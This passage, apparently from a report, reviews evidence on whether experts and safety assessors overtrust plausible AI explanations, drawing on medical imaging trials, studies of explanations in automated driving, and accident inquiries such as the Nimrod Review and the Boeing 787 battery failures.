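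Experts should defer to an AI less than students do, even if they are no better at reading explanations, because their own answers are more often right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, and that an AI is right 80 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the reader's. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her own reading. If the AI disagrees, she should divide these odds by 4, because the AI's odds of being right are 4 to 1. That leaves 2.25 to 1, so she should keep her answer with 69 percent confidence. A student who is right 70 percent of the time starts with odds of 2.3 to 1, which fall to 0.58 to 1 if the AI disagrees, so he should switch to the AI's answer.

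The student has followed the best policy he had, although it will sometimes make him give up a right answer for a wrong one. A person with no view of her own starts at even odds and should end up 80 percent sure of the AI's suggestion.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for injury or disease in the same X-rays of arms and hands. Participants answered alone, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

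| Correct answers | Alone | After heatmap | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points in total and radiographers' by 4.3. More than half of each fall came at the heatmap stage, before participants had seen a diagnosis. Students also became less accurate after seeing a heatmap when the AI was right, so the heatmaps may have confused them rather than caused overreliance. Students reported changing their minds after a heatmap more often than radiographers did (23.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent).

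The difference in accuracy between students and radiographers was not statistically significant. Rainey and colleagues report significant effects of the feedback only when the AI was right and when the X-ray showed injury or disease, so the falls of 9.6 and 4.3 points may be partly due to chance. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Many participants used their phones, and before seeing any feedback even the qualified radiographers were right only 57 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They were therefore less able to rely on their own judgment than they would have been at work.

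Trust fell in both groups during the study, by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. Participants seem to have realised that this AI was unreliable, but the study can't show whether this would have protected them over a longer period.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians who had trained in AI literacy. He cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

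Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. Experts who stick to their own answers are safer when the AI is wrong, but they lose some of the benefit when it is right.

### Explanations that doctors had corrected

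Experts can also help design explanations, which may make the explanations more plausible than they should be. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a network that recommends insulin doses. Their method scored the importance of each piece of patient data and of pairs of data, such as blood glucose combined with an earlier dose. Three specialists reviewed the results, and engineers turned their objections into constraints. The two groups repeated this process until the specialists confirmed that the explanations agreed with medical common sense.

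In simplified form, the software chose the importance scores α that made this quantity as small as possible:

L(α) = misfit to the network's outputs + λ × departure from medical knowledge

The first term keeps the explanation close to what the network does, and the second keeps it close to what doctors expect. A larger λ gives more weight to doctors' expectations, even if this makes the explanation less faithful to the network. The constraints affect only the explanation, whereas guided training of driving networks at least pushes the network towards using the pedestrian in its decisions.

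If the network had learned to raise the dose for an absurd reason, the constraints could remove that reason from the explanation. Or the specialists may have removed only statistical noise, which would make the explanations more faithful as well as more plausible. We can't tell from their approval which happened, because it measures only plausibility.

Junior clinicians became more accurate with the system's help, while senior clinicians' accuracy changed little. Both groups reported more confidence, so the seniors' confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, much as it did among the people who solved shape puzzles. This isn't necessarily overtrust, since a senior clinician whose dose was already right could reasonably feel surer when a good system recommended the same dose.

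### Trust and accuracy across 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table counts studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

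| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations seem to improve both trust and diagnostic accuracy, each in about 70 percent of studies. But some of the studies compared clinicians who had an AI and explanations with clinicians who had no AI at all, so the measured effect of the explanations includes the effect of the AI itself. In one of the better studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

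The difference between trust and accuracy is easier to see when the model is wrong. Several of the studies with mixed results found that explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If a model is usually right, their average accuracy improves even as they become worse at catching its mistakes. In one of the six safety studies, clinicians followed 86 percent of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both studies with a positive result used explanations designed to prevent overreliance, and one of them did so by presenting contrasting explanations.

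Clinicians' reports of their own understanding can be unreliable too. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that their perceived understanding of six kinds of AI output often differed from their actual understanding. In another study, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly detailed explanations. Their trust did not change, but the explanations became harder to understand and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate.

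Other results are evidence against a general tendency to overtrust. Radiologists who examined heatmaps for prostate scans trusted the AI less because the maps marked the wrong places. In the review's only real-time trial in a working hospital, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and didn't change their diagnoses.

These counts are a rough guide, since a study with three clinicians counts as much as one with a hundred. The median study had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Only six studies tested safety directly, which is too few to establish how often explanations make clinicians accept errors.

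### From clinicians to assessors

Like these clinicians, an assessor of a driving network has professional training, and her mistakes can kill people. But her task differs in ways that could make her either more or less prone to overtrust.

| | Clinician in these trials | Assessor of a driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong with this patient? | Is this network fit for use? |
| Time | Often under a minute for an X-ray, about five minutes for a simulated patient | Hours or longer |
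| Independent answer | Usually a diagnosis or dose of her own | An opinion on each frame, but often none on the whole network |
| Role | Uses the AI's advice to treat someone | Looks for reasons to reject the developer's claim |

The lack of an independent answer is probably the most important difference. Experienced radiologists and intensive-care physicians could compare the AI's advice with what they already believed. An assessor can do this for a single frame, since she can see that there is a pedestrian and that the car should brake. She can't look at a street and see whether the network relies on a billboard. On that question she is closer to the person at even odds in the fracture example, who should end up believing whatever evidence she receives in proportion to its reliability. If she overestimates the reliability of a heatmap, she has no diagnosis of her own to hold her back. (The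 section on blinded review covers whether committing to a judgement first helps.)

More time should help an assessor only if she can use it to run checks. In the chest X-ray experiment, people took 43 seconds with a rationale and 36 without one, but were no more accurate overall with it. An assessor who spends three weeks reading rationales may likewise learn little more than she would in a day. If she spent that time testing the network on edited frames, she could find faults that the clinicians in these trials had no means of finding.

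Her role may also protect her from overtrust. The clinicians were trying to diagnose patients and had not been asked to find fault with the model, while the radiologists who lost trust because of badly placed prostate heatmaps were evaluating the explanations. Perhaps experts are more critical when they are judging the AI, which would agree with the finding that heatmaps help more with questions about the AI than with questions about the image. This is a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways.

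Even a critical assessor may lack the right expertise. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial knew where pneumonia occurs, but the biased models still misled them. An assessor who knows roads and safety standards equally well may not know how much weight to give an odd or reassuring heatmap.

A closer medical parallel would be a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the biased pneumonia model after reading a file of its predictions and heatmaps. The committee could take weeks, ask for more tests or refuse, but none of the trials above included such a decision.

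## Studies of explanations in automated driving

Driving studies are closer to an assessor's subject than X-ray studies are, but most of their participants judged the car as passengers would. They watched or rode in a simulated car, received explanations of what it was doing, and rated how safe or confident they felt. Only one study below put a professional in the car, a safety driver who supervises automated vehicles on test drives. None of the studies asked safety engineers or independent assessors to judge a driving network from its explanations.

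Passengers lost confidence when explanations were wrong about the street, which looks like evidence against overtrust. Whether an assessor would also lose confidence depends on how the passengers knew the explanations were wrong.

### Correct driving with wrong reasons

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when a car drives well but its explanations contain errors. The 232 participants watched simulated clips of 10 to 30 seconds in which the car, for example, stopped for a pedestrian or avoided a driver who had run a red light. The researchers wrote the explanations, which appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read them aloud.

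Each participant saw nine scenes three times, with identical driving and a different explanation each time. For a car slowing for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The third version, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," gave the wrong action and the wrong reason.

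| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the three versions was statistically significant. After allowing for differences between people and scenes, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and a wrong action and reason together lowered it by 2.29. The corresponding drops were 1.08 and 1.85 points for comfort, and 3.24 and 4.16 for satisfaction. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if carrying out the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash.

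The researchers were surprised that people rated the driving lower even though it never changed, but the lower ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. If a car's software takes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may have a perception fault that matters at another crossing, and a careful viewer should trust it less. The error would not be evidence about the driving if a separate program wrote the explanation after watching the video. Participants couldn't tell which kind of system they were judging.

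Every clip in the experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether accurate explanations raised confidence. Participants saw each scene three times, which may have made the errors more obvious. They were young (23.6 on average), and many were students. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about automated vehicles were more confident in the driving (a correlation of 0.36). This may mean that experts are prone to overtrust, or only that enthusiasts read more about these cars. Kaufman and colleagues don't report whether the more knowledgeable participants reacted differently to errors.

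### Vague and specific explanations

A developer could avoid embarrassing errors by making explanations less specific. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected passengers to feel safer if vague wording hid the car's perception errors (*A Transparency Paradox?*, 2024). They put 39 people through three automated rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

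On one ride, the spoken explanations called every pedestrian a "road user", every moving vehicle or cycle a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". The other two rides had specific explanations. On one, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, with an error such as calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including a claim that a green traffic light was switched off. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. Participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

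| | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Average button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Comments calling the explanations plausible | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Comments calling the explanations implausible | 5 | 3 | 25 |

Specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety. The vague ride scored only 0.04 points below the specific ride with few errors, although according to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe. On the ride that exposed many errors, participants felt less safe than with few errors and were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also wanted to take over more than on the vague ride, but the difference from the specific ride with few errors was not significant.

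The earlier report *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the same averages for two of these rides, so it isn't independent evidence. But it also reports that specific explanations with few errors made people want to take over more than vague ones did (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that the details may have helped people predict the car's actions and notice where they would have driven differently. The researchers included no ride without explanations because they considered it established that explanations, including placebos, have positive effects.

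Participants said the specific explanations with few errors were plausible because they sounded correct and matched the street. Nobody had tested whether those explanations were faithful. The software used a decision tree, trained on driving data, to predict what the car would do, and turned the factors behind the prediction into a sentence. When the prediction was wrong, the software instead wrote a sentence from the simulator's records and a set of rules. The researchers then edited the wording and timing. Participants were therefore judging how well a sentence fitted the street, however the software had produced it.

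One participant wrote that general words made it feel as if the car "has a better understanding of the surroundings". This impression can mislead an assessor, because a network that confuses cyclists with pedestrians can still produce the true explanation "stopping for a road user". Sound and defective networks will both produce it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. "Stopping for a cyclist" is more useful evidence because it could be wrong.

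### Maps and sentences that people prefer

People may feel safest when attention falls where they expect it to, even if the record of attention isn't genuine. In 2017, researchers who had trained a network to predict where human drivers look tested its maps on 50 students with at least three years' driving experience. Each student watched five clips of real driving, blurred except where an attention map showed the driver looking. The maps came from the driver's recorded gaze, the network's prediction, or an average of many drivers' gaze. The students rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel in a car with a driver who looked at those places.

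The predicted maps got slightly higher safety ratings overall than the recorded gaze, even though the clips made with them were much blurrier. When the car was mostly going straight, the real driver's gaze got the lowest ratings of the three. Students correctly told human gaze from predicted gaze only about 55 percent of the time, and the clips they wrongly attributed to a human tended to be those they had rated as safer.

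These maps model a human driver's gaze, so they don't explain any driving network, and the ratings don't measure trust in one. The experiment is relevant only because viewers slightly preferred an imitation of a driver's attention to a true record of it. A developer who used attention-guided training to make a network's maps look more human might benefit from the same preference.

Written explanations also tend to score well in studies when they describe the street well. *UniDrive* (2026) reports a test in which 25 licensed drivers compared explanations by the UniDrive model with those by Video-LLaMA, a general video model. They chose the more useful explanation, the more accurate one and the AI they would trust more in their own car, and they clearly preferred UniDrive. "Accurate" meant that the explanation described the scene more precisely, so the question didn't test faithfulness.

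In *What's Happening* (2025), the share of volunteers who said they didn't trust automated driving fell from 47.4 to 14.2 percent after they used an interface that included explanations by a language model. Ratings before and after use don't show whether the driving deserved the extra trust. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) measured how well 83 licensed drivers understood driving scenarios under four conditions. Understanding a scenario is closer to a reviewer's task than feeling safe is, but the study measured understanding of the traffic situation, not of the network.

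### A safety driver on a test track

The best evidence that explanations can correct a professional's beliefs comes from a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, worked with a planner that generates several possible paths and scores each by how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. Write z for the network's internal summary of the scene and one path. The original planner computes

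score = R(z)

where R is its last layer. Their method, CW-Net, replaces this layer with two new ones:

score = R′(C(z))

C turns the summary into probabilities for named situations, such as "Close to cyclist" or "Approaching stopped vehicle", and R′ computes the score from those probabilities. The car's display shows the probabilities for the chosen path. They are faithful in one important sense, because the planner uses nothing else to score the paths.

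The names are less reliable. On test data, an average of only 23 percent of the situations C detected were really present, although it detected 77 percent of real cases. The number named "approaching stopped vehicle" could therefore make the car brake when there is no stopped vehicle on the road. The explanations also describe the modified planner and may not apply to the original. The modified planner's driving scores in simulation were within 1 percent of the original's, but similar scores don't show that the two planners make decisions for the same reasons.

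Kenny and colleagues tested the car on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In the first of three situations, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display suggested the car was too close to parked vehicles. When the driver moved away from them and switched self-driving back on, the car set off.

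The car then repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high probability for "Approaching stopped vehicle". When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. This ruled out the driver's explanation but supported the displayed one less firmly, because the test didn't show what at that location had triggered the false detection.

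The third situation is the most important for safety review. The car stopped for a cyclist in every test, yet the probability for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis confirmed that this caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs needed to account for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

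The explanation gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner's handling of cyclists, which would have seemed good to anyone judging by the car's behaviour. The driver acted on that doubt, whereas many of the clinicians and quality testers in earlier experiments noticed a warning sign and carried on. However, this was only one driver, who was sitting in the car.

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants to see whether other people would change their minds too. One group received the CW-Net explanation and a control group received a generic one, so the difference between the groups came from the content and not just from having an explanation. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

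The experiment included no false explanations, so it can't show whether people would have resisted one. Online participants couldn't move the car or remove the cone themselves, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation might have changed their minds just as easily.

### What passengers could check

Participants could see the errors about the scene in both studies, namely that the supposed cyclist in Kaufman and colleagues' study was a pedestrian and that the traffic light in Omeiza and colleagues' study was green. Kaufman and colleagues write that laypeople can catch such errors in driving but often lack the knowledge to notice mistakes in medical diagnosis or bird identification. They cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system.

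An explanation that is wrong about the network can pass the same check. Suppose the network that brakes for the billboard gives the explanation "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, this would count as accurate, and participants would have no reason to lower their ratings.

Chembu and colleagues replaced the rationales of current driving models with contradictory ones that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The researchers conclude that these models generate the rationale alongside the path instead of using it to choose the path. According to Manalu and colleagues, existing evaluations of driving models don't directly test whether the content of a rationale explains the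 path.

A reviewer can sometimes catch a problem by comparing two explanations of the same output. *FSDAM* (2025) describes a model that predicts where a driver will look, shown as a heatmap, and writes an explanation. In one failure, the text referred to a traffic signal and nearby traffic, while the heatmap mostly highlighted the vehicle ahead. The paper proposes linking the text and the heatmap more closely, which should reduce such contradictions. However, two explanations of a driving network could agree and both be wrong about what caused its output.

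The passenger studies therefore do not settle whether assessors overtrust plausible explanations. They do show that people penalise errors they can see, and that their opinion of an explanation affects their opinion of the driving. If convincing explanations improve that opinion as visible errors worsen it, a rationale that fits the street would raise an assessor's confidence in a network even if it had nothing to do with the network's decisions. Neither Kaufman and colleagues nor Omeiza and colleagues could test this, because their studies had no group that saw no explanations.

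An assessor should be at least as good as a passenger at spotting a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, since she can pause the video and check the log. But the developer's staff can spot it too, and will probably fix or remove it before she sees the file. The errors most likely to remain are those that nobody can find by comparing an explanation with the street. To find them, she would need to change something and see whether the car still stops, as the safety driver's team did with the cone.

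## What inquiries and practitioner studies show about safety review

Assessors may test what a car is reacting to, as the safety driver's team did, or simply accept the picture in the file. The best way to find out which they do would be to give professional assessors the file on a defective driving network, include explanations in half of the copies, and compare the number of approvals for the two versions. Nobody appears to have published such a controlled study with safety engineers or independent assessors, for driving or for any other learned system.

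The closest evidence comes from accident inquiries, which reconstruct how professionals reviewed safety evidence when lives depended on it, and from interviews with people who build and check models. The accidents below involved aircraft, a spacecraft, an oil well and a home-insulation scheme. None involved a neural network or a heatmap. Inquiries also start from accidents, so they leave out reviews that caught a fault in time.

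### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire-suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), usually called the Nimrod Review, traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

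Three organisations worked on the Nimrod fleet's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

| Organisation | Role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
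| Ministry of Defence project team | Managed the work and wrote the third phase | Did not read BAE's reports carefully, and classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports |

Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

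A good record can justify confidence, but it also makes people respond less to warnings. In the invented example from the section on theory, a heatmap that looked wrong lowered the reviewer's confidence from 80 to 62 percent. If she had started at 99 percent, the same map would have lowered it only to 97.5 percent. That small drop would be right if she had good grounds for the 99 percent. The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF had begun to use them much more heavily.

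The case is strong evidence that professionals can overtrust a system, but weak evidence that plausible explanations make them do so. QinetiQ's staff never read BAE's reports, so the reports can't have persuaded them. The aircraft's record and BAE's misleading account of its work seem to have reassured them instead. A heatmap in the unread reports, good or bad, would have made no difference. QinetiQ's independence did little to prevent the overtrust, so the title "independent adviser" is not enough to protect against it.

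### Safety work that reassures more than it informs

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, studied a problem that can arise even when people read the reports. They say that a safety activity exhibits *probative blindness* if it gives people more confidence than is justified by what they learn from it about real problems. In the terms used earlier, people treat the result as though it had a high likelihood ratio when the true ratio is close to 1.

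They searched the official reports on four accidents for examples. An activity counted if it was carried out, was intended or believed to provide information about safety, and did not change the organisation's beliefs. The reports also had to link the activity to a cause of the accident.

In one case, two lithium-ion batteries failed on Boeing 787s in January 2013. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had tested the effect of a short circuit in one cell by driving a steel nail through it. From a single documented test, the company concluded that the fault would not spread to other cells or start a fire. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing relied on Thales's analysis. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then reviewed Boeing's assessment and did not find the problem.

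The assessment concluded that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours, a rate nearly 400,000 times higher, though two events give only a rough estimate.

Several organisations had reviewed the battery, but their reviews were not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same nail test, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. Likewise, if a safety engineer, her manager and an independent assessor all look at the same forty heatmaps, their agreement provides little more evidence than one person's opinion.

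GS Yuasa also had a good service record, with more than 14,000 similar cells in use and no case of the runaway overheating that later occurred. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is about one cell in 4,700, even if all those cells had faced the same conditions as the cells on the 787.

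The company inspected every battery with a CT scanner, looking for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1 percent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect, so a clean scan was no evidence that a battery was free of them. Similarly, a good heatmap on a frame without the billboard doesn't show how the network would respond to the billboard.

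On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, by contrast, the test worked, but the crew explained away the result. They checked the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the seal was leaking. The pressure rose several times. The crew put this down to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside squeezed the pipe, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. The smaller pipe showed no pressure, so they accepted the seal, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well then blew out, killing 11 people.

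Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until the result is favourable. An engineer could do the same with explanations. If one heatmap method highlights the billboard, she might decide that the method is unreliable, try two others, and file the map that highlights the pedestrian. She might be right about the first method, since heatmap methods do have faults, but she would be overconfident if she questioned only the maps she disliked.

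Uncertainty can also disappear as a finding passes from one group to another. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam that had struck the wing. Their software predicted dangerous damage. They believed this prediction was exaggerated and judged the damage acceptable, but they weren't confident in that conclusion. Most of the doubt had gone by the time the conclusion reached the mission managers. Similarly, a developer's engineers may know that a heatmap changes when they alter a setting, while the assessor sees only the finished picture.

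Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which beliefs about safety were known to have mattered, so their cases can't show how common these problems are. They also accepted the investigators' accounts of the causes, and they call their explanations for probative blindness "cautious hypotheses". Their test depends on hindsight, because an inspection that correctly finds nothing wrong may leave beliefs unchanged too.

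### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). One of her main objections is confirmation bias, because people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe and so look for evidence that it is. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares safety cases with other ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

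The objection applies to assessors as well as authors. In *NYTimes* (2014), a safety engineers' mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's suggestion that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as an adversary. If she is right, an assessor who receives a heatmap headed "The network responds to pedestrians" will tend to check only whether the map fits the heading.

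Proponents reply that competent outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from it badly. The 787 is a partial answer, since people in much the same position reviewed its battery assessment several times and missed the flaws. But they may have missed them for other reasons, such as lack of time or knowledge, so this doesn't prove confirmation bias.

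*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message in another thread on the list, objects to the term "confirmation bias." It accepts that people might more often wrongly conclude that a system is safe under a safety-case regime, but doesn't accept confirmation bias as the reason. It also points out that some systems are safe even though the arguments for them have many flaws. The message reports from personal experience that assessors who used safety cases worked in the same way as those in civil aviation, and that some companies presented the same case for the same equipment under both regimes.

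Other researchers take the risk of confirmation bias more seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers only write them at the end of a project, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern. The evidence for the value of safety cases cannot settle the dispute, and they describe it as poor because it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects.

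Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite the Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave also complained of "paper safety", but he called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry keep them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" because people should use them to manage risk, not to assume safety.

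The proposal is useful for explanations, whatever one thinks of the name. A developer gathering evidence under the heading "The network responds to pedestrians" will naturally file the frames in which the red patch is on a pedestrian. Changing the heading to "The network may brake for something other than the pedestrian" would require the developer to look for frames in which it brakes for something else.

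A reviewer can catch some errors from the argument alone. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a list of fallacies compiled from works on logic and from real safety arguments, including circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. It is circular to argue that a heatmap must be accurate because it marks the pedestrian, and that the network must use the pedestrian because the heatmap marks it. A careful reviewer can spot this without knowing anything about neural networks, but she still wouldn't know whether the heatmap was faithful after the circular reasoning was removed.

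### How practitioners use explanations

Interviews show more of everyday practice than inquiries do, because the people interviewed are not explaining a disaster. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and software. They distinguish builders, who develop a model, from breakers, who check it, and consumers, who use its results. An independent assessor's job is closest to that of the breakers, who include auditors checking that a model meets legal requirements and who may not know much about machine learning.

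Many of the practitioners had tried the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, but they were generally uneasy about them because the results were unstable and the methods were hard to understand. One data scientist in finance said that LIME gave very different results depending on the random number that started the calculation. This is evidence against the idea that professionals accept explanations uncritically. However, the people with doubts were mostly builders, who could run the method twice and see the results change, which a reviewer who receives one printed explanation can't do.

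Builders also judged a model's plausibility by which inputs influenced it most. One said the strongest influences were usually "rather banal things" and the more interesting ones came fifth or sixth. He was looking for insights a business could use, but a shortcut could rank just as low. A reviewer who reads only the top of the list, or looks only at the reddest part of a heatmap, could find everything she expects and miss the shortcut.

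Practitioners also used explanations to win the trust of colleagues. A data engineer at a large bank said that choosing a model's inputs with the compliance team made it easier for data scientists to gain that team's trust later, when the model came up for validation. Early involvement may have helped the compliance staff understand the model, in which case their trust could have been justified. It may also have made them partly responsible for the model they were checking. Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether these reviewers approved more bad models.

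Some of the practices they describe don't depend on anyone finding an explanation convincing. Builders and breakers wrote test cases that specified what a model should do, and builders looked for unusual inputs on which it might fail. Pasting the billboard into frames of clear road, as suggested earlier, would be one such test.

The interviewees were volunteers who described their own work, and the researchers found them through personal contacts and recommendations. Two worked in transportation, but on problems such as recommending places and handling claims, so neither described reviewing a driving network.

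Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, interviewed 42 people and excluded six interviews, mainly because of a lack of relevant experience or a language barrier. They identified 18 recurring quality problems and traced most of them to inadequate tools, organisational difficulties or gaps in practitioners' knowledge, the last two of which are hard to fix with better explanation tools such as heatmaps.

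### What independence requires

Safety standards and regulations usually require someone other than the author to review the evidence. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety documentation, audits its safety management and tests the vehicle. US federal regulators, however, have traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. None of these approaches specifies how much weight an assessor should give a heatmap.

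An audit can also be independent without examining the vehicle. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases looked at the process rather than the substance. He quoted a witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. When a developer announces that an outside firm has audited its safety programme, it matters what the firm examined, because it may have tested the driving network or only confirmed that the developer has a procedure for reviewing heatmaps and follows it.

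### Conditions that could change an assessor's judgement

Assessors' working conditions could make them more or less prone to overtrust than the people in the experiments. Nobody has measured these effects in people who assess driving networks, but some are easier to reason about than others.

The choice of frames is one of the easier problems to address. Suppose a developer has heatmaps for 10,000 frames and 5 percent of them look wrong. The developer could fill a thick file with only good maps, since there are 9,500 to choose from. If the assessor picks 60 frames at random instead, she has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad map (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Random sampling protects her only if the fault shows up in the maps often enough for a sample to catch it.

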